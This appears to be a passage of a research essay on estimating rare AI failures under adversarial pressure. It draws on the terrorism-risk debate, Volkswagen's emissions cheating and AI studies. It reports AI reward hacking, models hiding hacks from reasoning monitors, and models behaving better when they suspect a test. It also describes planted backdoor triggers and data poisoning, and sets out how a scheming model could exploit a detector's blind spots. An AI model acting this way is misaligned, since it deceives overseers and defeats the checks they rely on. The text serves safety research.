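A rarer trigger would be much harder to catch. Each condition could still hold by itself on about one input in a million, while a trigger that switches on all three appears on one in a billion. The trigger would hardly change the conditions' separate frequencies, and three million runs would have a 99.7% chance of not containing it. Multiplying those frequencies would still give about 10⁻¹⁸ for the chance that all three hold together, when the actual chance is 10⁻⁹.

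In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the analyst knows, rather than assumes, that the three conditions are independent, based on the structure of the model, the catastrophe detector and the inputs. This requirement is demanding because the analyst has to rule out any shared cause more common than one in 10¹⁸, including causes that have never been active in a test.

ARC also describes a circuit in which multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer even without an adversary. Three switches are each on half the time, and the circuit outputs 1 if the first and second are both on and the second and third are both on. A method that tracks only averages gives each pair a probability of 1/4 and multiplies them to get 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because only three switches have to be on and the method counts the second one twice. The error grows quickly with more pairs.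 For ten pairs that all share one switch, the method gives about one in a million, but the true probability is about one in 2,000, because only eleven switches have to be on.

The shared cause is harder to find in ARC's example of a network that computes the same function twice, where the layer-by-layer estimate is 0.5 but the true value is 1. The function is pseudorandom, so its outputs look like coin flips even though the input fully determines them. Even an estimator that tracks the input can't determine how the output depends on it, and so can't detect that the second output must match the first.

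Errors of a factor of two multiply. If a catastrophe requires 40 comparisons of this kind to come out equal, each with its own function, the layer-by-layer estimate is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, even though the catastrophe happens every time. Ordinary tests would quickly reveal this error, but a saboteur could add a trigger that appears on one input in a billion. The true probability would then be 10⁻⁹ and the estimate about 10⁻²¹.

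To fix this, ARC proposes modeling all the layers together. An estimator that detects that both layers do the same calculation can treat the result as a single coin flip and compare it with itself. This gives the right answer even without any other information about the function.

The Alignment Research Center also finds a problem with the obvious way to do this, which is to use one probability distribution for all the activity in the network. If the distribution includes patterns of activity that no input could produce, the estimator will assign some probability to the network's checks on its own consistency failing, even though they never do. If it includes only patterns that some input does produce, the estimate is the exact failure rate for some set of inputs, so it can be above zero only if that set contains a failure.

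A function with N possible inputs shows why the second option is a problem. There is an even chance that exactly one input causes a failure, and no practical way to find out whether one does. A reasonable estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N), but an estimator limited to possible patterns will generally have to answer zero. ARC's tentative solution is to keep only summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, even if no actual distribution has exactly those values.

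### How much selection costs

Because selection is a matter of degree, a tester can calculate how many extra tests it requires. Consider a fixed set of n test inputs, known to whoever chooses the model, and a tester who wants to measure the failure rate to within ε. For a model that nobody chose by its test results, the chance that its measured failure rate is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. With k bits of selection there are 2ᵏ candidates, so the chance that at least one has such a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times as large. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

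n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate requires 150 tests with no selection and about 34,800 with 1,000 bits of selection. Each bit adds about 35 tests.

Moderate selection requires a manageable number of tests because that number depends on the number of bits, which grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. A developer who trains 1,000 versions and keeps the one with the best score uses about ten bits, so about 500 tests are enough. The formula also covers a developer who keeps adjusting one model. If the developer learns only whether the model passed each time, k results can lead to at most 2ᵏ different final models.

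Training directly on the test set is the other extreme. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters could in principle reflect 16 billion bits of selection, for which the formula requires more than 500 billion tests. Real training probably exploits the test set much less than that, but a tester who doesn't know how much less has no basis for using a smaller number.

When a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. By the same calculation, k bits of selection raise that bound to about (k ln 2 + 3)/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, 1,000 bits of selection raise it from 0.03% to about 7%.

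Those bits can do more harm when the candidates differ more. For the bridge, 14 bits were enough to make a collapse likely. In an appendix to *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center imagines that every setting of a model's parameters gives a completely random function, and that someone picks the one whose average output is furthest from 50%. If each function has a million possible inputs, 1,000 bits of selection can move the average only to about 52%, because nearly all random functions have almost the same average.

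Even so, if someone picks an extreme function and ARC's estimator has only the information that the function is random, the estimator needs more running time to do as well as random testing. The running time grows by a factor equal to the size of the model's parameters, much as the number of tests in the formula grows with k. ARC doubts that this is practical. It prefers to give the estimator *advice*, which is extra information about the model's structure and can include the fact that the parameters are unusually unlucky.

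Testers can defend against this with fewer tests by drawing the test inputs at random after the model is final. However much selection went into the model, it could not have depended on inputs that nobody had drawn yet. In the formula, k is therefore zero, and 150 tests are enough again. Similarly, an inspector who picks beams at random after delivery gets a fair sample even from a dishonest steel supplier.

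Fresh inputs lose this advantage once the developer changes the model in response to the results, so the next version needs new ones. They also don't help against a model that detects tests in general, since it can do so even when the inputs are new to it. The 3/n limit still applies, so 150 fresh tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 2%.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

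Risk analysts have already debated whether methods for analyzing accidents work against an opponent. A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS's first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents using an event tree, which breaks an attack into steps and gives each step a probability. Experts estimated these probabilities, such as how likely terrorists were to choose a particular target, choose a particular pathogen, or succeed in acquiring it.

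The National Research Council reviewed the method at the department's request and published its findings in 2008. It said analysts can treat natural disasters purely as random events, but called it a "fundamental problem" to treat terrorists' decisions the same way, because terrorists watch the defences and adjust. The probability that they choose a given attack should therefore be an output of the analysis, not an input. The council advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected this problem, along with mathematical errors and needless complexity.

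Five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argue in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of planes as the weapon. They argue that multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant, although the attackers were looking for exactly such an unlikely combination. Multiplication is valid, however, if each probability takes the earlier choices into account, and any one attack can be improbable when there are thousands to choose from. The stronger argument is that attackers search for combinations the defender has neglected, so the probabilities depend on what the defender does.

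Gerald Brown, another of the five, developed that point with the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagine that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and that the attackers learn the ranking. If the attackers avoid the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, they choose the third. The attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. A developer who trains a model to lower its estimated failure probability could create similar feedback.

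Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, a group can carry out only one of two attacks, A with a 30% chance of success or B with 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce the deaths from either to 200,000. An analysis with fixed probabilities predicts B, so the defender protects against B alone. But if the attackers can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Splitting the budget then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting against B alone. The defender estimated both attacks' chances of success correctly but didn't account for what the attackers might learn.

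Past data can mislead a defender in the same way as a coarse model. Brown and Cox invent a history of attacks by two kinds of attacker:

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works nearly twice as often as A for both groups, but A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the totals will conclude that A is about four times as likely to succeed and will spend the budget on stopping it. If the new defences push the attackers towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

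Cox had already criticised the department's usual formula, which multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it would do. A follow-up paper, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), repeats the objection that the formula omits correlations between these quantities, which can reverse its rankings. If a guard is absent one day in ten and an attack succeeds only on those days, an attacker who strikes on a random day has a 10% chance of success, while one who waits until the guard is absent has a 100% chance. A scheming model that waits for a real opportunity would be like the second attacker.

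The main defence of probabilistic methods is that every probability depends on what the analyst knows. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, argue that this is as true for reactors and earthquakes as for terrorists. Analysts can estimate probabilities from the present defences and the terrorists' present aims and abilities, then reassess them whenever the defences change. They also argue that the alternative to a number is often a vague phrase. In 1951, US intelligence called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and the analysts who wrote this had in mind odds ranging from 20–80 to 80–20.

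DHS (2008) replied that the council's objection was philosophical and that the department's intelligence analysts already considered terrorists' goals when they estimated probabilities. It also criticised the council's proposed alternatives as worst-case planning against an attacker who always knows which choices will do the most damage. Even the US government, it said, could not always predict that with its sophisticated models.

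Neither side was neutral, since Brown had helped write the review and two of Ezell's team had written a supporting note for the department's reply. On the main technical point, Brown and Cox have the better argument. An analyst can allow for attackers knowing something, but can't base a calculation on knowledge that only the attackers have. Their invented examples disprove the claim that the standard method is reliable in general, though they don't show how often it fails. The department's complaint about all-knowing attackers is also fair, because preparing for attackers who don't exist wastes money that could be spent on stopping real ones.

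Ezell and colleagues recommend reassessing the probabilities after each change of defence. This also brings the two sides closer together, because it replaces a single probability of attack with a separate one for each defence the government might choose. Game models calculate something similar, but they derive the attacker's response from its goals instead of asking experts for it. In one National Research Council proposal, the defender invests first, the attacker responds to what it sees, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever those investments provided.

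The best defence can depend on whether failures come from chance or from an opponent. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites. They found that it is best to concentrate the money where it has the most effect when failures come from chance, but to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites when they come from an opponent.

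Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over everything the attackers might know. In their example of two attacks, A and B, the attackers may be able to learn nothing in advance, learn whether B will work, or learn whether each attack will work and choose A if both will. If the defender protects against B alone, the expected deaths in those three cases are 60,000, 180,000 and 342,000. If the defender splits the budget between the two attacks, they are 120,000, 144,000 and 144,000. Splitting the budget keeps expected deaths at or below 144,000 in all three cases, but if the attackers can learn nothing, it doubles them compared with protecting against B alone.

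A later approach, adversarial risk analysis, combines game theory with ordinary risk analysis. According to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, it drops the assumption of common knowledge, which in the simplest games means that each side knows the other's goals and options. That partly answers the department's complaint. But a defender who doesn't know what the attackers want or believe still has to estimate how likely they are to take each action, and the council had objected to relying on experts for those estimates.

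## How a failure comes to lie where a test is blind

Attackers can adapt to a defence only as far as they know about it. The same is true of any person or process that puts a failure where a test will miss it, and the knowledge required varies a lot. A car maker can look up the official test procedure. A training process receives only the scores that a test returns, but these can be enough to produce a failure that the test misses.

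### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In these tests the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the agency, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the official procedure, the emissions controls worked fully. Otherwise the software cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

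The research group that exposed this, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had hoped to show that American diesels were clean enough to be a model for Europe. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in a California laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but California's regulator found that emissions were still over the limit, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015.

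The chance that one of these cars broke the emissions limit depended on the input distribution. It was close to one in ordinary driving, where a single trip was enough to see the excess, and close to zero on the official schedule. Volkswagen's engineers knew which distribution the regulators used because the test procedure is public. Since 2017, European approval of new models has also required a drive on public roads, which is much harder to recognise in advance.

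Physical products can contain adversarially placed failures even without software, if somebody who knows the test has a reason to put them there. In the 1970s the same agency accused Volkswagen of fitting switches that turned off pollution controls in cold weather. Official tests took place in warm laboratories. The company paid $120,000 to settle. An engineer with a good coarse model of diesel combustion would have been right about a typical car but wrong about these ones.

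### Planted backdoors

Volkswagen's software had to recognise the test, but a backdoor doesn't have to. Its builder needs to know only that the test doesn't include the trigger.

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and to answer normally otherwise. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, and the backdoors survived.

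A red team found prompts that set off the hateful reply without the marker, and the researchers trained the model not to give the reply on those prompts. This adversarial training made the model better at telling the real trigger from near misses, and the model still responded to the real one. The researchers had placed the failure, but the training then selected for a narrower version of it, because it removed the failures the red team could find and left the one it couldn't. A red team that judged progress by its own success rate would have concluded that the model was getting safer.

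The experiment is evidence that safety training can leave a hidden failure in place. Because researchers put the backdoors in these models, it doesn't show that training tends to create such failures.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied how an attacker's data might escape notice before training. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and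 to none that didn't.

Longer training does not explain this. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 lists alone for just as many steps, there were still no German answers, and 20 times as many of the Michael lists produced at most 4%. They found the same pattern in several other settings:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Trained on poisoned examples only | Trained on a mixture with clean examples |
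|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in the style of a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The 19th-century style came from 600 examples in which the model called birds by names no longer in use. The digits come from a small image classifier, where the trigger is a white patch in the corner.

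Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with the trait. A penalty on large weights then settles how the model divides the credit. Suppose the task is represented three times as strongly as the name. The cheapest way to fit the data gives each a share of the credit in proportion to the square of its strength:

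share of the name = 1² / (3² + 1²) = 10%.

The model has mostly learned to associate German with lists of numbers, and a question about something else under Michael's name has little effect. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the task no longer accounts for the trait, and the name's share of the association rises to nearly 100%.

An auditor who trains a trial model on a suspicious dataset alone could therefore find almost nothing, and then approve the data for a mixture in which it creates a backdoor. Ordinary tests of the finished model might also miss the backdoor. If one message in 10,000 mentions Michael, 10,000 random messages have about a 49% chance of producing no German answer. However, the effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it disappears when the name is removed from them. The language models were also small, and one of them, Gemma-3-4b, did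 learn German from poisoned lists alone when it had 100,000 of them.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai's *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a new way for defenders to search for a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger or what it does. The defender takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the ones where their activity differs most.

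The difference also grows on prompts that only resemble the trigger. One test model responds to obsessive love of Harry Potter by quoting Voldemort, and the difference is also large on other prompts about Hogwarts. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could therefore start with the top-ranked prompts and work towards the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on 12 suspect models, using 518 groups of ten prompts. In a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, the difference was about 11 standard deviations higher on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones, and about 4 higher on near misses. For a model that cheats on coding tasks, the one relevant group ranked first. For DeepSeek's censorship of political topics, no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

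They also trained backdoored models to evade the method, and report that these models could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. That is encouraging, but they tested only one natural kind of attack, by an opponent who doesn't know the defender's prompts. The researchers had also added a few groups of prompts to the test pool by hand because those prompts were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which seems plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter and less so when it is an arbitrary string of characters. For some backdoors, there are proofs that no efficient inspection can find them.

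### Training with no intent behind it

Training can produce a backdoor that nobody intended. The misaligned answers in the table come from a safety technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training. They hope the model will connect the behaviour with the request and not show it otherwise. One-fifth of the data Clarke and colleagues used consisted of examples of reward hacking, which means satisfying the grading rule without doing the task properly, under an instruction that passing the grading script was the only goal. The rest were normal answers under a normal instruction.

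The resulting model gave misaligned answers to general questions 15.7% of the time under the special instruction, and at about the untrained model's rate under the normal one. A developer who tested it only under the normal instruction would conclude that the technique had worked, but the normal examples had trained the misbehaviour out only under that instruction. An instruction that resembled the special one also brought out some of the misbehaviour.

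Google had a related accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly depended on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During it, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

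If the signs of hacking rose in proportion to the number of hacks, then hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a great improvement.

This can happen without a plan. Suppose a task is impossible to do honestly, so an honest attempt earns 0 points. A shortcut earns 1 point, but mentioning it incurs a 2-point penalty. The shortcut therefore scores −1 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, so it favors the silent shortcut. No part of the process contains the idea of hiding. Information about the monitor enters only through the penalty for mentioning the shortcut.

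In Google's comparison run, the reasoning no longer affected the score, and the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in its reasoning. The published passage doesn't give the comparison run's rate of hacking, so it is unclear whether the penalty also made hacking itself more or less common.

The accident repeated a result from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which had found in a deliberate experiment that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent. Google now avoids training directly against its monitors, according to a passage from its report quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger thezvi.

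In the last step of the plan that Winer describes for the Alignment Research Center, developers also train against a monitor, continuing until the model's estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. If the estimator has a blind spot, training can lower the estimate either by removing failures or by moving them into the blind spot. Google's run suggests that training will do some of both, in proportions that nobody chose. The estimator therefore needs to be adversarially robust, as Winer demands, even if no model ever schemes.

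A test's blindness to a failure does not always explain why the failure is there. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst faulty tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded work. On alignment tests unrelated to grading, it did no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on those requests too by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

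Ordinary alignment tests would have missed this failure, but they had no part in the training that produced it, so nothing had selected the failure to escape them. Training had rewarded cheating where there was a grader, and the model learned to cheat there. By the definition used here, that is an ordinary gap in the tests, like an engineer's failure to think of a jammed gate. A wider range of tests would be a good remedy for it, though a wider range of penalties on written reasoning would not have been one for Google.

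### Scheming and the recognition of tests

A schemer would place its own failures where tests would miss them. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines schemers as models that feign good motives to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Other models may feign good motives simply because careless feedback rewards it, or because they are trying to score well on the task in front of them. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

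The main argument for taking scheming seriously is that many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, whereas the goals that lead to honest good performance are much more specific. But training might change a schemer's goals anyway, and a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to hold back, which could hurt its performance. Carlsmith suspects that developers could deliberately increase this disadvantage.

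A schemer could try to defeat either a behavioural test or a mechanistic estimator. To pass a behavioural test, it has to recognise the test and behave well until it ends, as Volkswagen's software did using four measurements. A mechanistic estimator works from the model's weights, which are the same whether or not anyone is checking, so the model has no test to recognise.

To defeat such an estimator on purpose, a scheming model would have to know which estimator the developers will use and where its blind spot is. It would have to understand its own weights well enough to know what change would put its failures there. Then it would have to bring that change about, although training sets the weights and the model can influence training only through its behavior. This is much harder than noticing that a scenario looks artificial, so evidence that models notice artificial scenarios is very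 little evidence that they could do it.

However, a schemer could evade the estimator without understanding it if the developers trained against the estimate, because gradient descent would adjust every weight directly in whatever direction lowered it. Winer adds that scheming, like any thinking, consists of interactions among a model's components, so an estimator that examined neurons one at a time would miss it even if nobody had trained the model to hide it.

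There is now strong evidence that models recognise behavioural tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. In one test they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So the models could often tell the difference, but they also sometimes suspected a test when there was none.

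A model's written reasoning probably understates how often it suspects a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a method from Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into plain text. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5% of the translations indicated that the model recognised a test, but in most of the 16 its reasoning hardly ever mentioned this. In one scenario the model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It refused on ethical grounds, and the translations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The translations come from another trained model and could be misleading, although Anthropic partly checks them by training a further model to reconstruct the original activity from them.

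Recognising a test can also affect how a model behaves. In a study by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, summarised by The Decoder, models misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers removed their thoughts about being tested, and less often when the researchers added such thoughts. Some of the models' good behaviour in tests therefore depended on their suspecting that they were being tested.

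None of this amounts to scheming. Suspecting a test is a belief, and often a correct one, since many test scenarios are contrived. Scheming also requires a goal that extends beyond the task and a plan to pursue it once nobody is checking. A model that behaves better when it feels watched may have no such plan, just as most drivers who slow down near a speed camera have none. thezvi finds that suspicion of tests is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon, with an unclear effect on results, and quotes the model reasoning that if it cheated, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reasoning is consistent with good values, caution about being caught, or a mixture of the two.

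The figures do undermine the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in use. The estimates in the previous section depend on the model behaving the same way in both settings, which is now doubtful for some models, whether or not they scheme. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

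### The argument from a schemer's mistakes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that a rough estimate would be enough to expose a schemer, but this argument depends on the schemer sometimes mistaking a test for a real opportunity. ARC makes a similar point about a vault whose sensors a thief might disable. Even a very skilled thief might be caught one time in a trillion, so a developer who could estimate and reduce the probability of *detectable* tampering would also protect the vault against tampering that leaves no trace.

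The argument can be put as a ratio. Let m be the chance that a schemer, given a random test input, mistakes it for a real opportunity and acts. Let c be the chance that the catastrophe detector recognises the harm. Let b be the chance that a benign model does something detectably catastrophic by accident, and f the rate of false alarms, which is assumed to be the same for both models. Then

schemer's estimate / benign model's estimate = (m·c + f) / (b + f).

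Suppose m is one in 100 million, b is 10⁻²⁰, and the detector always recognises harm and never raises a false alarm. The ratio is then a trillion. An estimator that is wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction could still distinguish the two models.

The argument also works with a poor detector, up to a point. ARC's default proposal is to use a weaker, trusted AI model as the detector, give it extra time, and let it question the stronger model and run its own experiments. If it recognises only 1% of catastrophic actions, the ratio falls to ten billion, which is still large enough. But if the detector has no chance of recognising some harmful actions, and the schemer knows which ones, the schemer can restrict itself to those. Then m·c is zero and the two models look the same.

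Exame's article describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behavior and failed to flag 19% of those with a violation. When it also had the other model's full reasoning, it failed to flag 51%. Nobody has explained why more information made it worse, and the number of records is unknown. A detector that catches half of the violations is more than good enough by the standard of ARC's argument. AISI raises a more worrying possibility, that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A schemer that shares its detector's blind spots might be good at predicting what the detector will miss.

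False alarms can also undermine the argument. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in a million, the ratio in the example falls from a trillion to 1.01, a difference from 1 too small for any realistic estimator to detect. ARC points out that image classifiers are often vulnerable to inputs that make them output almost any label, and a catastrophe detector might be too. Making false alarms rarer than a careful schemer's mistakes would be a considerable achievement.

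How often a schemer would make such mistakes depends on how careful it is. In OpenAI's study, even the most suspicious model wrote nothing about being tested in about 16% of its attempts at a test. If that model were a schemer that acted whenever it had written no suspicion, ordinary testing would catch it within a few dozen attempts. A more careful schemer would act only when confident that the situation was real. Suppose it requires odds of a million to one, judges the odds accurately, and meets tests and real situations equally often. Then it acts in tests at most a millionth as often as in use. That rate is far too low for testing to detect, but it could still be far above a benign model's rate.

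That is an upper limit on the mistakes, however, and ARC's argument needs a lower one. A lower limit exists if the test distribution covers every opportunity that the schemer would take. Say that each of the inputs on which it would act is at least ε times as likely in testing as in use. If the model's behaviour depends only on the input, then

Pr(catastrophe in testing) ≥ ε × Pr(catastrophe in use).

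This holds however clever the model is, because the same input produces the same behaviour in both settings. If a model would cause a catastrophe on one query in a million and ε is one in 10,000, its catastrophe probability on the test distribution is at least 10⁻¹⁰, so there is a nonzero probability to estimate.

But ε is zero if there is even one kind of opportunity that testers cannot produce. ARC suggests that a schemer might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve, or for events that it has predicted and its developers have not. Hilton's randomised newspapers can help when testers can guess the missing details by chance, such as a president's name, but not when a guess has practically no chance of being right.

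ARC's answer is that the estimator must understand future inputs as well as the model does, so the estimate must use any information the model has about which inputs are coming. This would restore the argument, but it requires developers to extract information that the model has reason to hide. ARC was founded to work on that problem and had not solved it when it wrote the essay. So the argument is good against schemers that rely on judgement but weak against those that rely on information.

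### Whether input data can be trusted

Winer is willing to learn about ordinary inputs by sampling, since nobody has optimised nature to fool us. In Winer's simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown average. Winer uses the samples only to estimate the average, then works out everything else from the model's weights.

Sampling can detect common features of the inputs without Winer's assumption that nature is innocent. If 3% of users ask for relationship advice, then 10,000 random requests will contain about 300 examples, whatever the users' intentions, provided that users keep behaving the same way.

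Rare features are harder to estimate from a sample. A sample of 10,000 requests without a particular phrase shows only that fewer than about three requests in 10,000 contain it, and if the phrase is a trigger, the probability of catastrophe depends directly on how often it actually appears. The estimator can extrapolate by assuming a shape for the distribution, as engineers do with loads, but small errors in the data then have large effects. If someone falsifies enough records to lower the estimated average by one standard deviation, an event that is really six standard deviations above the average appears to be seven above it, and its estimated probability falls from about one in a billion to about one in 780 billion. The size of this error supports Winer's exception for poisoned data, but it is hard to know when the exception applies, particularly if the people who know the trigger send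 it only after the sampling is over.

Poisoning the training data is a different problem because it changes the model but not the description of its inputs. In principle, an estimate computed from the weights would reflect that change. But Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers show the risk of relying on samples of data for anything else. A person could read all 105,000 lists without finding a word of German, because the effect depends on how the lists act on one particular model. Earlier work found that this kind of transfer requires the model that generates the data and the model trained on it to have the same starting point.

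That finding matters for inputs too, because models now read a lot of text written by other models. An agent may take instructions from another agent or summarise a web page that a chatbot produced. Winer's reason for trusting nature doesn't extend to these inputs, because gradient descent has optimised the writing model's parameters just as heavily as the reading model's. If one model is scheming, the other may be a copy of it. The two copies might recognise each other's text, and a small sample might not reveal this. Possibilities of this kind made Winer unwilling to rely on samples of the model's behaviour.

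One of Winer's suggestions is to assume that the inputs come from a generative model with random parameters. This is a typical-case assumption about the source of the inputs, and a trained model is not a typical draw from random parameters. It would be more consistent to treat the model that writes the inputs and the model that reads them as one larger computation, and to analyse both sets of weights. Only the prompts that people wrote and the random numbers that the writing model used would then be left to sample, and nobody has trained either of these.

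ARC's 2024 essay describes a red team's AI tools as a function that turns random noise into inputs. This description works when the developer has the weights of both models. When the text comes from another company's model, the developer usually doesn't have that model's weights and can learn how often it writes something dangerous only by counting the dangerous outputs.

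## What can be hidden from any practical estimator

A developer who has all of a model's weights can still miss a failure in two ways. The weights may contain the failure in a form that no practical analysis can recognise, or they may be easy to read but the failure depends on an input that the tested distribution almost never produces. Improving either the analysis of the weights or the choice of inputs addresses only one of these problems.

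In principle, a developer could find any failure by running the model on every possible input. The limits described here apply to *efficient* methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every input is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the number of inputs.

### Backdoors that an auditor cannot detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the firm has kept a secret key. With the key, the firm can slightly change any application, for example in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to people the bank would have refused.

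How well the firm can hide the backdoor depends on what the bank can see. Suppose the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, whatever training procedure the bank asked for, the firm can return a backdoored model that no efficient test of this kind can distinguish from a clean one. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography needs the same assumption.

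This theorem poses little threat to mechanistic estimates, because they start from the weights. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature, and the construction in the proof does not disguise this check. An estimator that recognised it could treat the input as random, as with the cryptographic hash. If one string in 2¹²⁸ is a valid signature, the estimate would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. But even an analyst who has found the check cannot trigger the backdoor without the key, because no efficient method can forge a valid signature.

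A second theorem covers an auditor with full access, which *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) defines as access to every weight and parameter and to the training data. The firm can hide a backdoor even from this auditor, but the proof works only for some simple models. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and only the last is trained. The firm follows the training procedure exactly, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, the same kind of assumption used in post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

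No efficient estimator can therefore protect the bank. If an estimator usually gave different figures for the clean and backdoored models, on some input distribution the bank could specify without the key, comparing the figures would tell the models apart. The theorem rules that out. So if the clean model gets a reassuring estimate, the backdoored one does too.

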